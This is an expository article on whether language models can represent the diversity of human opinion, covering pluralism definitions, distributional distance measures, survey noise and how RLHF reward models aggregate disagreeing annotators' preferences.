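# Whether AI models can represent the diversity of human populations and their values

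## What it would mean for a model to represent a population

Language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text in reply to text. By the start of 2026, almost a billion people used general-purpose AI systems for work and learning, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Those people disagree about politics, religion and much else. "Alignment" is work on making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, and pluralistic alignment is the branch that tries to build models that can reflect such disagreement without settling it in favour of one view. How far a single model can do this depends first on which of several meanings of "represent" is intended.

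In May 2026, the polling firm Gallup asked 1,001 American adults whether abortion should be legal under any circumstances, only under certain circumstances, or not at all. Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026) reports that 33% chose any circumstances, 48% chose certain circumstances, 17% chose not at all, and 3% gave no opinion.

Suppose people ask a model the same question. It could give the most common answer, "under certain circumstances", every time. It could describe all three positions and the reasons for each. It could answer as a committed opponent or supporter of abortion, whichever a user requests. Or it could give one short answer at random, so that out of a thousand replies about 500 name the middle position, 300 the most permissive and 200 the most restrictive. A model can be good at one of these tasks and useless at another. For example, it never reproduces the shares if it always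 lists the three positions. When it does reproduce them, each person gets only one opinion, and one person in five gets the opinion that is least common in the country.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, gave names and definitions to every behaviour in that list except the single best answer.

Sorensen and colleagues call a model Overton-pluralistic if its output for a question x contains every answer in the window W(x), the set of all reasonable answers to x, and no others. A single response can meet this definition by synthesising the whole set. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer is correct if somebody can verify it conclusively, or if nearly everyone, whatever their background, would accept it. An answer that falls short of this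 standard is still reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it.

The definition depends on what counts as "reasonable". Somebody has to decide which answers fall inside the window, perhaps by setting a minimum level of support. On the abortion question, a threshold of 10% includes all three answers, while a threshold of 20% excludes a position that about one in six Americans holds. A window that is too wide creates what Sorensen and colleagues call false balance, where weak positions appear on an equal footing with strong ones. They suggest stating how much support each answer has.

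Under steerable pluralism, a model answers from a requested perspective. It receives a question x and an attribute a, which may be a value, a school of thought or a group of people, and its response must be consistent with a or follow from it. Here too, somebody must decide which attributes to allow. An ethical theory may allow only one faithful answer to a moral question, but members of a group usually disagree. Gallup found that 66% of Republicans thought abortion should be legal under certain circumstances, 26% under none and 7% under any, so the instruction "answer as a Republican" has no single right reply. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, an October 2026 survey of the field, add that a change in the answer is weak evidence that the model represents the group accurately. A model can respond strongly to a group's name and still reproduce a stereotype.

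Distributional pluralism is the random answer in the right proportions. A response distribution is the share of people, or of model outputs, that gives each possible answer to a question. A model is distributionally pluralistic if, for each question x and answer y, it is as likely to give y as the population is:

P(y | x, model) ≈ P(y | x, population)

Whether a model's distribution of answers is close enough to a population's depends on the distance measure chosen. Sorensen and colleagues consider this match crucial when a model stands in for a population, as when researchers try out a survey on simulated respondents before paying for real ones. They would not want it in customer support, where a company needs the same answer each time. A model that matches a population will also repeat common opinions often, including harmful ones, and whether a model should mirror opinion at all is a separate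 question. For many open-ended questions, nobody knows how often people give each answer, so the model has no known distribution to match.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that one model may be unable to satisfy all three definitions, and that Overton and distributional pluralism in particular may conflict. This conflict seems limited to responses to the same prompt, where a model can't both list every position and pick one at random. The definitions allow a model to list the positions when a user asks for an overview and to pick one at random when a researcher asks for a one-word survey answer.

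### Whose answers count

Distributional pluralism is defined relative to a population, and Wu and Bodhwani argue that the other two kinds of pluralism also need a specified population. This reference population is the defined set of people whose answers or judgments researchers compare with a model's. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three types: aggregate populations, countries and regions, and subgroups whose members share one or more traits, such as age or religion. Even a national sample counts as aggregate if researchers don't divide it up or compare it with other countries. Combining the three types of population with the three kinds of pluralism gives nine possible targets. One is a response that covers the views that members of a particular subgroup actually support.

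The choice changes the target a great deal. These are the shares, in percent, that Gallup reports for the abortion question (the remainder had no opinion):

| Reference population | Legal under any circumstances | Legal under certain circumstances | Illegal in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 33 | 48 | 17 |
| Men | 23 | 56 | 15 |
| Women | 40 | 41 | 19 |
| Aged 18–34 | 48 | 35 | 14 |
| Aged 55 and over | 22 | 55 | 20 |
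| Republicans | 7 | 66 | 26 |
| Independents | 32 | 46 | 17 |
| Democrats | 55 | 36 | 8 |

A model that used the national shares to speak for Republicans would put 33% on an answer that 7% of them give.

A model can also match the national figure while getting the subgroups wrong, because the national figure is a weighted average of the subgroup figures and their errors can cancel. Wu and Bodhwani construct an example with two groups of equal size and two possible answers, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still gets the overall figure of 50% exactly right, but it is badly wrong about both groups.

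A reference population also needs a date. Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong* reports that 29% of Americans wanted less immigration in June 2026, down from 55% in 2024, so a model that matched American opinion in 2024 would now misrepresent it. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) lists such shifts in opinion among the difficulties of distributional pluralism. Another is choosing whether to represent global users, local communities, experts or historically marginalised groups, which polling cannot settle.

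Serving one user well is a different aim from representing a population. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) contrasts group-based alignment, which calibrates a model to the views of a population, with individual-based alignment, which models one person. Researchers disagree about how the two are related. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalisation as steerable pluralism because the model is steered to one user's values. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related problem outside their scheme. The techniques overlap, but the aims seem worth keeping separate because they have different tests of success.

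Gallup's abortion figures show how predicting individuals' answers differs from representing the population. A model that had to guess each respondent's answer from party alone would do best by guessing "any circumstances" for Democrats and "certain circumstances" for everyone else. It would be right for 55% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 46% of independents, but it would never guess "illegal in all", the view of 17% of the country. A model that drew its answers at random in the national proportions would represent the country perfectly, but it would agree with the person asking only a little over a third of the time. A model that gave everyone the most common answer would agree with that person 48% of the time.

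### What a language model is

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the prompt, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, gives the example of the phrase "The study found that", after which a model might put 8% on "participants", 6% on "women", 5% on "men" and smaller amounts on thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, until the model produces a marker that ends the reply. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole reply:

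P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

A language model defines a probability distribution over texts, given a prompt. Distributional pluralism is a natural standard for such a model because the model already has a distribution of responses to every question, which researchers can compare with the distribution from a survey.

A model's replies also depend on how the software picks each token. Most systems use a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. Suppose a model gives three one-token answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At a temperature of 1, the replies follow those shares. At 0.5, the software in effect squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, so the shares become roughly 66%, 24% and 11%. If the software always takes the most likely token, everybody gets the most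 common answer, even if the model's probabilities match the population exactly.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run the model over trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. At each position, they adjust the parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and facts about the calendar of 2009.

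A base model can continue a prompt in many voices because many people wrote its training text. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes this as an ability to play different characters. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that such models estimate the distribution of what humans would say in a given dialogue. Sorensen and colleagues give a reason to expect something similar. If internet users often gave answer y to question x, training pushes the model to produce y about as often. But the population in that argument is the people who wrote the text, weighted by how much each of them wrote, which is not a representative sample of a country.

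Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue the same next-token training on examples of instructions with good responses. The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People choose the response they prefer from two or more responses to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that estimates how much people would like the response. The language model then writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. In an example from Lambert, the post-trained model Tülu 3 405B answers the prompt about the president in 2006 with two sentences that give the president's name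 and the dates of his two terms.

Lambert notes that RLHF is now only one part of post-training. Developers also train models on problems in areas such as mathematics, where software can check the answer, and some methods learn directly from people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Gallup's question has no answer that software could check, so the training signal for questions like it has to come from people's preferences or another model's imitation of them.

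### Four senses in which a model is bounded

The claim that one model is too limited to hold everybody's views can mean four separate things, and later sections test each of them.

A model's size may limit how well it can represent a population. Its finite number of parameters must encode whatever it can reproduce about every group on every question, along with grammar, chemistry and programming. If size is the limiting factor, larger models should represent people better, and below some size no training method would help.

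The limit may instead be in the data. A model can learn how young Republican women answer a question only from text or surveys that bear on their answers. Gallup breaks its abortion figures down by sex, race, age, education, party and income. Crossing all six gives 324 combinations, so 1,001 respondents average about three per combination. Making the model larger doesn't add data, but more interviews would help, as would sound assumptions about which groups resemble each other.

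Another complaint is that a standard reward model gives a response the same score whoever is asking, although the people whose choices trained it disagreed. Sorensen and colleagues say RLHF implicitly assumes that models should fit the "average" human preference, which treats the variation between people as noise. This is a choice about what to train for, so it would remain even in a model with unlimited size and unlimited data about everyone. Developers could reverse it by training several reward models, or one that takes account of who is judging.

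Last, a model gives one response at a time. A short reply that picks one answer to Gallup's question can't show that 48% of respondents chose one answer and 33% another. The model can show this split only over many replies, or in a longer reply that sets out the positions and perhaps states how many people hold each. A larger model or better surveys wouldn't change this, and a human spokesperson for the same 1,001 people would have the same problem.

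## How representativeness is measured

To find out whether any of these limits matters in practice, researchers must measure how far a model's answers are from a population's. They usually take a multiple-choice survey question, look up the share of people who gave each answer, estimate how often the model gives it, and compute a distance between the two distributions. Changing how they estimate the model's shares can move a model from worst of three to best.

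### Three distances

Let P(y) be the share of the reference population that gives answer y, and Q(y) the share of the model's outputs that give it. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1 and equals the smallest share of the model's replies that would have to change for their distribution to match that of people's answers.

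Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(y) log₂[P(y)/M(y)] + ½ Σ Q(y) log₂[Q(y)/M(y)]

An answer with a share of zero adds nothing to its own sum. With base-2 logarithms, the result also lies between 0 and 1. Some papers use natural logarithms or report the square root, so Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state which version they mean.

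Wasserstein distance is for answers that have an order, such as a scale from "agree" to "disagree". It counts how much of the distribution has to move and how many steps it has to move. If F(y) is the share of answers at y or earlier on the scale, then

W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(y) − F_Q(y)|

Dividing by the number of steps from one end of the scale to the other gives a figure between 0 and 1.

Suppose 60% of a population agrees with a statement, 20% is neutral and 20% disagrees. Two models each get one fifth of the population wrong:

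| | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | TV | JS | W, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 60% | 20% | 20% | | | |
| Model A | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.039 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.039 | 0.20 |

Model A's shares differ from the population's by 0.2, 0.2 and 0, and half the sum of these differences is 0.2. The average of the two distributions is 50%, 30% and 20%. The population's divergence from this average is 0.041 and the model's is 0.037, and the mean of the two, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0.039. The population's running totals are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the model's are 0.4, 0.8 and 1. They differ by 0.2 at one point, and dividing by the two steps of the scale gives 0.1. Model B's running totals are 0.4, 0.6 and 1, which differ from the population's at two points.

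Suppose model A misreports some supporters of a policy as neutral, while model B misreports the same number as opponents. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon ignore the order of the answers, so they can give both models the same score. Wasserstein distance gives model B the larger error, but it assumes that all steps on the scale are equally large, and it has no meaning for unordered answers such as a choice of party. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses Wasserstein distance for ordered questions and total variation for the rest.

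All three measures can be small even when a model leaves out a minority entirely. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a subgroup whose members split 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers. A model with shares of 70%, 30% and 0% is only 0.1 off in total variation, although it omits the third answer. A model with shares of 60%, 30% and 10% is also 0.1 off, but it keeps all three. If the answers are ordered, the rescaled Wasserstein distance is 0.05 for both models. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is sensitive to proportional changes, so it is higher for the model that drops an answer (0.057) than for the other (0.010). Still, 0.057 looks like a good score, so researchers have to check for missing answers separately.

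Averaging over people also hides errors. When a model swaps two groups' figures of 80% and 20%, as in the earlier example, the total variation distance is 0 for the whole population but 0.6 for each group. Computing the distance for each group exposes the error, but researchers must then decide how to combine the groups. If they weight groups by number of respondents, large groups dominate the result. With equal weights, small, poorly measured groups count as much as large ones. Reporting the worst group's score reveals concentrated failures, though that group may be the one with the fewest respondents. Wu and Bodhwani note that even a model fairly close to every country's distribution can compress or exaggerate the differences between countries.

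### Responses that list several views

A single response that sets out several positions, the aim of Overton pluralism, has no shares to compare. Wu and Bodhwani use two fractions instead. Let H be the set of views that people hold or regard as defensible, and M the set of views in the response:

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

If people hold four views, and a response gives three of them plus two that nobody holds, its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/5. A model could raise its coverage by listing every position it can generate, but any positions that nobody holds would reduce its validity. Neither measure depends on how many people hold each view.

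The hard part is building H and deciding whether a passage expresses a view in it. OvertonBench, a benchmark of 60 questions, starts with opinions that people wrote in their own words and groups those people into opinion clusters. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated version in which a second model predicts, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well a response represents each person. A cluster counts as covered if its average rating passes a threshold. The paper also changes the second model's instructions. A response that sets out five positions may include a person's view without being what that person would say, so the new instructions reward including the view and don't require the whole response to agree with the person. This fits the definition of Overton pluralism better, but scores under the two sets of instructions aren't comparable.

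Other benchmarks take views from text that people wrote for other purposes. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), PluralEval extracts opinions from online crowd discussions and clusters them. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) clusters the points that book reviewers make, then clusters the reviews by the points they combine. It measures Overton pluralism by the share of clusters that the model's reviews reach, and distributional pluralism by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the human and model distributions over clusters. The human samples are the same size as the model's because coverage rises with the amount of text.

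In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to American rulemaking, in which federal agencies publish proposed rules and invite public comments. They collected 42.3 million comments and asked models how proposed rules should change. Only 18–30% of the models' feedback matched anything in the human comments. This is a low validity score, but an objection can be sound even if no commenter raised it. Most of the models covered the government's claims best, by as much as 68%, and labour unions' claims worst, by as little as 26%. A language model judged whether two claims matched, and it agreed with a human 87% of the time in a blind check of 52 pairs.

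### Three ways to read a model's distribution

The oldest method for survey questions is to list the answers in the prompt as A, B, C and D and record the probability of each letter as the next token. This takes one calculation and has no sampling error. It made sense for base models, which follow instructions so poorly that researchers often couldn't interpret their written answers (*Look at the Text*, 2024). With assistants, however, the first-token probabilities can favour one answer while the text of the reply gives another. *Look at the Text* shows a case of this with Llama 2 7B Chat, a small assistant from Meta, and *My Answer is C* (2024) reports the same kind of mismatch in work with American opinion surveys.

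Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question many times and counting the replies. It comes closest to the definition of distributional pluralism because it records the answers the model actually gives. It is also laborious. Williams and colleagues drew 500 replies to each of 193 questions from each of 21 model set-ups, about two million in all. The results also depend on the temperature setting. When they raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, the average distance from the human answers fell from 0.223 to 0.192 for one of their methods. That change is larger than the 0.021 difference between their two methods at 0.9, the temperature they chose.

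The last option is to ask the model what percentage of Democrats would choose each of the answers A, B, C and D, which requires no sampling.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared first-token probabilities and stated percentages with a shortcut for sampling, in which the model writes a string of 30 answers in one reply. They began with a coin. The prompt gave the probability of heads and asked the model to simulate a flip. The first-token probabilities were far from the number in the prompt, while the strings and the stated percentages came much closer. They then turned to political surveys, international surveys and a new set of ratings of books, and told the models which group to represent. The table gives average total variation distances:

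| | First-token probabilities | 30 answers in one reply | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |

GPT-4 is the worst of the three models by first-token probabilities and the best by stated percentages. Giving every answer equal weight, which requires no knowledge of how people answer, would give a distance of 0.363. All three models do worse than that by first-token probabilities, mainly because the probabilities are concentrated on one or two answers. Flattening them with a higher temperature reduced GPT-4's distance to 0.273 but barely helped Llama. Some of the distance in the middle column is due to chance, since even 30 draws from the true human distribution would be off by 0.115 on average.

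Asking for percentages also gives more accurate results with most newer general-purpose models. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on economic games and a personality questionnaire. Each model predicted people's answers one person at a time, which were then pooled, and separately stated the whole distribution. For questionnaire answers predicted from demographic traits, Claude Opus 5's pooled predictions had a Wasserstein distance of 0.73 steps from the real distribution on a five-point scale, compared with 0.36 for its stated distribution. For GPT 5.6 Sol, the distances were 0.88 and 0.39. Centaur-70B, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, was less accurate when it stated the distribution, with a distance of 0.78 compared with 0.43 for pooled predictions. Pooling can itself cause errors, because a model that gives the most likely answer for each person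 will produce too narrow a distribution even if it can state the true spread accurately.

The right measure depends on the claim being tested. Stated percentages measure what a model knows about a population, while sampled replies measure what its users get. Meister and colleagues point out that ordinary software can draw answers at random from percentages the model has stated. If a model can state a distribution but not reproduce it, a lack of capacity to store the information is a poor explanation for the failure, so a bad first-token score is weak evidence that the model is too small.

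### Wording and the order of answers

With any method, the result depends on how researchers word the question. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, used a popular online test of 62 political statements, each with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They wrote ten versions of the opening question that differed by little more than a word, such as "view" for "opinion", and set the temperature to zero so that chance played no part. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral 7B on 14. Both models stayed in the same quarter of the political map, but their positions varied by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020.

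Most earlier studies with this test had also instructed the model to pick an answer. When Röttger and colleagues left that instruction out, each of their ten models failed to choose on at least about a quarter of the statements, and three versions of GPT never chose. Of 100 such replies that they read closely, 63 gave arguments for both sides. A multiple-choice test has to discard these replies, though some might score well on coverage.

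Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar effects in larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 survey questions with human answers from 15 countries, reversed the order of the options, and separately varied whether the models replied with a number or the words of the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that, so reversing the options could make a model seem to match a different country.

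Khan and colleagues revisited a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. The original test forced GPT-4o to choose between two options. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries, and when they removed it, the ranking of countries returned. They conclude that such answers are largely a product of the format. This seems a sound warning against inferring a fixed set of values from forced choices. But the neutral replies may also be a habit from post-training, and a forced choice could reveal a preference that the model otherwise doesn't express, so neither format is clearly the more accurate measure.

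Comparisons with a survey can naturally start from the wording and options that the human respondents saw. Researchers can then vary these and report how much the result changes. When Williams and colleagues reversed the order of the answers, the model's average reply shifted by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, ten times the gap between the two methods they were comparing. Order also affects people, but usually modestly. To correct for the effect, Williams and colleagues reversed the order for half of the samples, which cancels the lean towards one end of the list. However, pooling two sets of replies with different averages makes the model look more varied than it is under either order.

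These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and the one in Williams and colleagues' study was very small. Current models may be steadier.

### Noise in the survey

The human distribution is also an estimate. Suppose a population splits evenly on a yes-or-no question and a survey reaches 100 people. The standard error of the share that says yes is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05. The average size of the error is about 0.8 times the standard error, or 0.04. With two answers, total variation distance is the difference between the two shares of "yes", so a model that matched the population exactly would still be 0.04 away from the survey on average. If the researcher also estimates the model's distribution from 100 replies, the expected distance rises to 0.056.

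If a population is evenly split between two answers, a survey of 1,001 people, the size of Gallup's abortion poll, will miss the true share by about 0.013 on average. With three respondents, the average per subgroup when Gallup's six traits are combined, the average error is 0.25. Averaging distances over more questions doesn't remove this error, because distances can't be negative and so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. A model can therefore seem to represent small subgroups worse than large ones only because the survey reached fewer of their members. Weighting, translation and question wording add uncertainty that this calculation leaves out.

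Huang and colleagues estimate the noise by resampling. They draw a new sample of the same size from the human answers, putting each answer back after drawing it, and measure the distance between the new sample and the original. The average distance over 1,000 repetitions is a floor that no model can be expected to beat. On the questionnaire task with demographic traits, the floor is 0.26 steps. It is that high because the 1,000 test answers are spread over 50 questions, about 20 per question.

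Across nine tasks, the distance between the best pooled predictions and the human data averaged 4.6 times the noise floor. Huang and colleagues interpret this as substantial room for improvement. For the best stated distributions, the ratio is about 2.6 overall and about 1.4 on the questionnaire task. Much of the apparent failure therefore comes from how the models were asked, and on some questions little of the gap remains after accounting for noise.

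### Whether answers go together as they do in people

The distances described so far compare answers to one question at a time. For example, two policies might each have 50% support in two countries. In one country the same people support both policies, and in the other the supporters of one policy oppose the other. A model that answers each question independently at random, in the right proportions, would match both countries perfectly on these distances. It still wouldn't represent either country, because its answers to the two questions are unrelated.

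Williams and colleagues tested for this with the World Values Survey, an international academic survey. They chose 193 questions and ten subgroups: men, women, people over 30, older people, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, people from the Middle East, liberals and conservatives. They compared two methods, both built on the small language model Phi-3-mini, with the unaltered model as a baseline. Persona prompting asks the model to answer as a person with stated traits. OpinionGPT adds a small set of extra parameters for each subgroup, trained on posts from a matching Reddit forum such as AskAGerman.

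On single questions, fine-tuning came closer to the human answers than persona prompting did, with an average distance of 0.198 for OpinionGPT and 0.219 for persona prompting. OpinionGPT improved on the baseline for all ten subgroups, and persona prompting for all but liberals. Persona prompting beat OpinionGPT for only two subgroups. Its answers also varied too little. Depending on the subgroup, personas gave the same answer all 500 times on 6 to 17 questions, whereas OpinionGPT often produced more disagreement within a group than the survey found.

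To measure how answers to different questions are related, Williams and colleagues excluded 18 questions whose answers have no order and computed each subgroup's average answer to the other 175. For every pair of questions, they then calculated the correlation across the ten subgroups. If groups that put more weight on family also show more respect for authority, that pair has a positive correlation. This gives 15,225 correlations for the survey and the same number for each method. They compared each method's correlations with the survey's. The correlation between the two sets shows whether the same pairs of questions are related in both, and the root mean square error shows how far apart the values are. They repeated the analysis with the questions merged into 12 topics.

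The results can be compared with a floor and a ceiling. The floor comes from shuffling the survey's subgroup averages separately for each question, which removes all links between questions. The ceiling comes from splitting the survey's respondents into random halves and comparing the two.

| | Questions: correlation | Questions: error | Topics: correlation | Topics: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
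| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| Shuffled survey | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
| Two halves of the survey | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

Persona prompting was worse than OpinionGPT on single questions, but it is better at reproducing which answers go together. OpinionGPT doesn't reproduce this pattern at all for topics, though it still has the smaller error at the level of questions. Both methods are far closer to the floor than to the ceiling, and survey noise can't account for this, given how well the two halves of the survey agree.

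Williams and colleagues suggest that OpinionGPT's separately trained parts diverge, whereas the personas all use one shared model that relates the groups to each other. They didn't test this explanation. The choice of Reddit forums may also matter, because people who post on a forum for American liberals are an unusual sample of people worldwide who place themselves on the left.

The experiment covers a single small model, so larger models may not fail to the same degree. Its correlations are calculated from the averages of ten overlapping subgroups rather than from individual answers, and group averages can rise and fall together even when the answers of individuals within each group are unrelated. The data can't show how individual answers are related, because the model answered each question separately and no simulated person answered more than one. Williams and colleagues describe a design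 in which each simulated respondent completes the whole questionnaire with the earlier answers in view, but they leave it to later work.

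## What is lost when one reward stands for many people

The distances in the previous section describe finished models. Some of the gap they measure may arise in post-training, when developers fit a reward model to the choices of many annotators, the people who compare responses. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response y a score r(y), and the chance that someone chooses a over b depends only on the difference between the two scores:

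P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scored option a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The model has only one r, so it assumes that everyone shares the same scores and that disagreement is noise. If 73% of annotators choose a over b, Bradley–Terry puts a one point above b, as though each annotator would choose a 73% of the time. The fitted scores would be the same if 73% of annotators always chose a and the rest always chose b.

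### How pooled choices become a vote

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when annotators score responses differently, a reward model learns to rank the responses by a voting rule called Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average share of the vote in head-to-head contests with the other responses.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each annotator always chooses the response they rank higher.

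| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 0.4 |

B gets the highest reward. If nobody had ever written C, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40.

The proof is short. Once training has found the best scores, a small change to any one of them no longer improves the fit. Setting the derivative for response a to zero gives

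Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a over b), summed over the other responses b

The left side is the total vote share that the fitted scores predict for a, and the right side is the share it actually got. A higher score raises the predicted share against every rival, so the scores must be in the same order as the totals in the table. Here the fitted scores are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. They imply that 58% of annotators would choose B over A, when only 40% do. No scores could fit all three contests. Everyone chooses B over C, which requires a very large gap between their scores. Since A beats B, A would then have to beat C almost every time, but it doesn't.

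The result assumes unlimited data, a freely adjustable score for every response and evenly sampled pairs. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying mathematical identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Siththaranjan and colleagues added the case where the reward model's input leaves out something that affects the choices, such as who is choosing.

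If some responses come up for comparison more often than others, each comparison counts in proportion to how often it occurs. In the example, A overtakes B once C makes up less than a fifth of the responses on offer. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, tested this on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much each political group valued each answer, then varied how often each answer would come up for comparison. The Borda order could change on 306 questions, and the winner on 136. For half of the 306, the order could change with a sampling distribution less than 0.23 from an even one in total variation distance. This dependence on sampling remains even with infinitely many comparisons.

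Halpern and colleagues explain that adding paraphrases of one response can change the rewards of unrelated ones. This matters for language models because they write many near-copies of the same answer. One remedy gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but somebody must then decide which responses count as similar.

Routine data processing can also change the winner. Some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. In the example, A would then win because it has a majority against both rivals. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows more generally that different training losses implement different voting rules. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about elections, proves that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized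 Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) notes that the theorem's formal conditions don't carry over directly to RLHF, which fits continuous scores. The example still breaks one of them, because the choice between A and B depends on whether C is present.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also exploit the rule. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and their favourite, A, would win.

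B is still a reasonable choice, since nobody ranks it last and 40% rank A last. If everyone values a first choice at 2, a second at 1 and a third at 0, the Borda totals are exactly the average value of each response, and B is the best of the three. But if the 60% value A at 10 instead, everyone would make the same choices, yet A's average would be 6 while B's stayed at 1.4.

### What anonymous choices leave out

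Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A minority needs the information badly. Pooling all users' choices favours leaving it out, although including it would do more good on average.

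The impossibility proof assumes that people choose without noise, so people who prefer the same response choose it every time, whether their preference is slight or strong. Their choices therefore don't show how strong their preferences are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, choices are noisy, and people with weaker preferences choose less consistently. If everyone shared the same scores, enough comparisons would reveal the exact differences between those scores.

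When people differ, their pooled comparisons may not show which response is better on average. Suppose each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with their own scores, and that 80% of people prefer X to Y by 0.5 while 20% prefer Y to X by 4.6. Members of the large group choose X 62% of the time and members of the small group choose it 1% of the time, so X wins 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.01, or 50%, of the comparisons. Averaged over everyone, however, Y is better by 0.2 × 4.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.52. If the large group instead prefers Y by 0.5 and the small group prefers X by 4.6, X still wins 50% of the comparisons but is now better by 0.52. The data would also be the same if everyone were indifferent between X and Y.

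Shirali and colleagues prove that this holds for any continuous model of noisy choice, as long as there are at least two responses and two types of people. Without information about the annotators, no method can always learn which response has the higher average value. Comparing averages also requires that one person's 0.5 mean as much as another's, which choices alone can't establish.

Researchers can learn more if they know which answers came from the same person. If each person in the example compared X and Y twice, with fresh noise each time, 62% would give the same answer both times, compared with 50% in the population where nobody cares. That difference would show that the population is divided, but not which side cares more. A third comparison would show which side cares more, because 24% of people would choose Y all three times and only 19% would choose X all three times. In practice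 people remember their earlier answers, so researchers would have to use different pairs and assume something about how preferences on one pair relate to preferences on another.

Even anonymous data can be sufficient under a strong enough assumption. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) assumes that each person's values are a weighted sum of known features of a response, with weights that vary from person to person. One comparison per person is then enough to find the response with the highest average value, but not to find out how unequally people value it. Two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of weights. The limit on anonymous data is therefore a limit on what can be learned without assumptions about structure. In practice, the usefulness of this result depends on whether such features capture what people care about. Forced two-way choices create another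 ambiguity because they conceal ties, which *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) separates from lasting differences between people.

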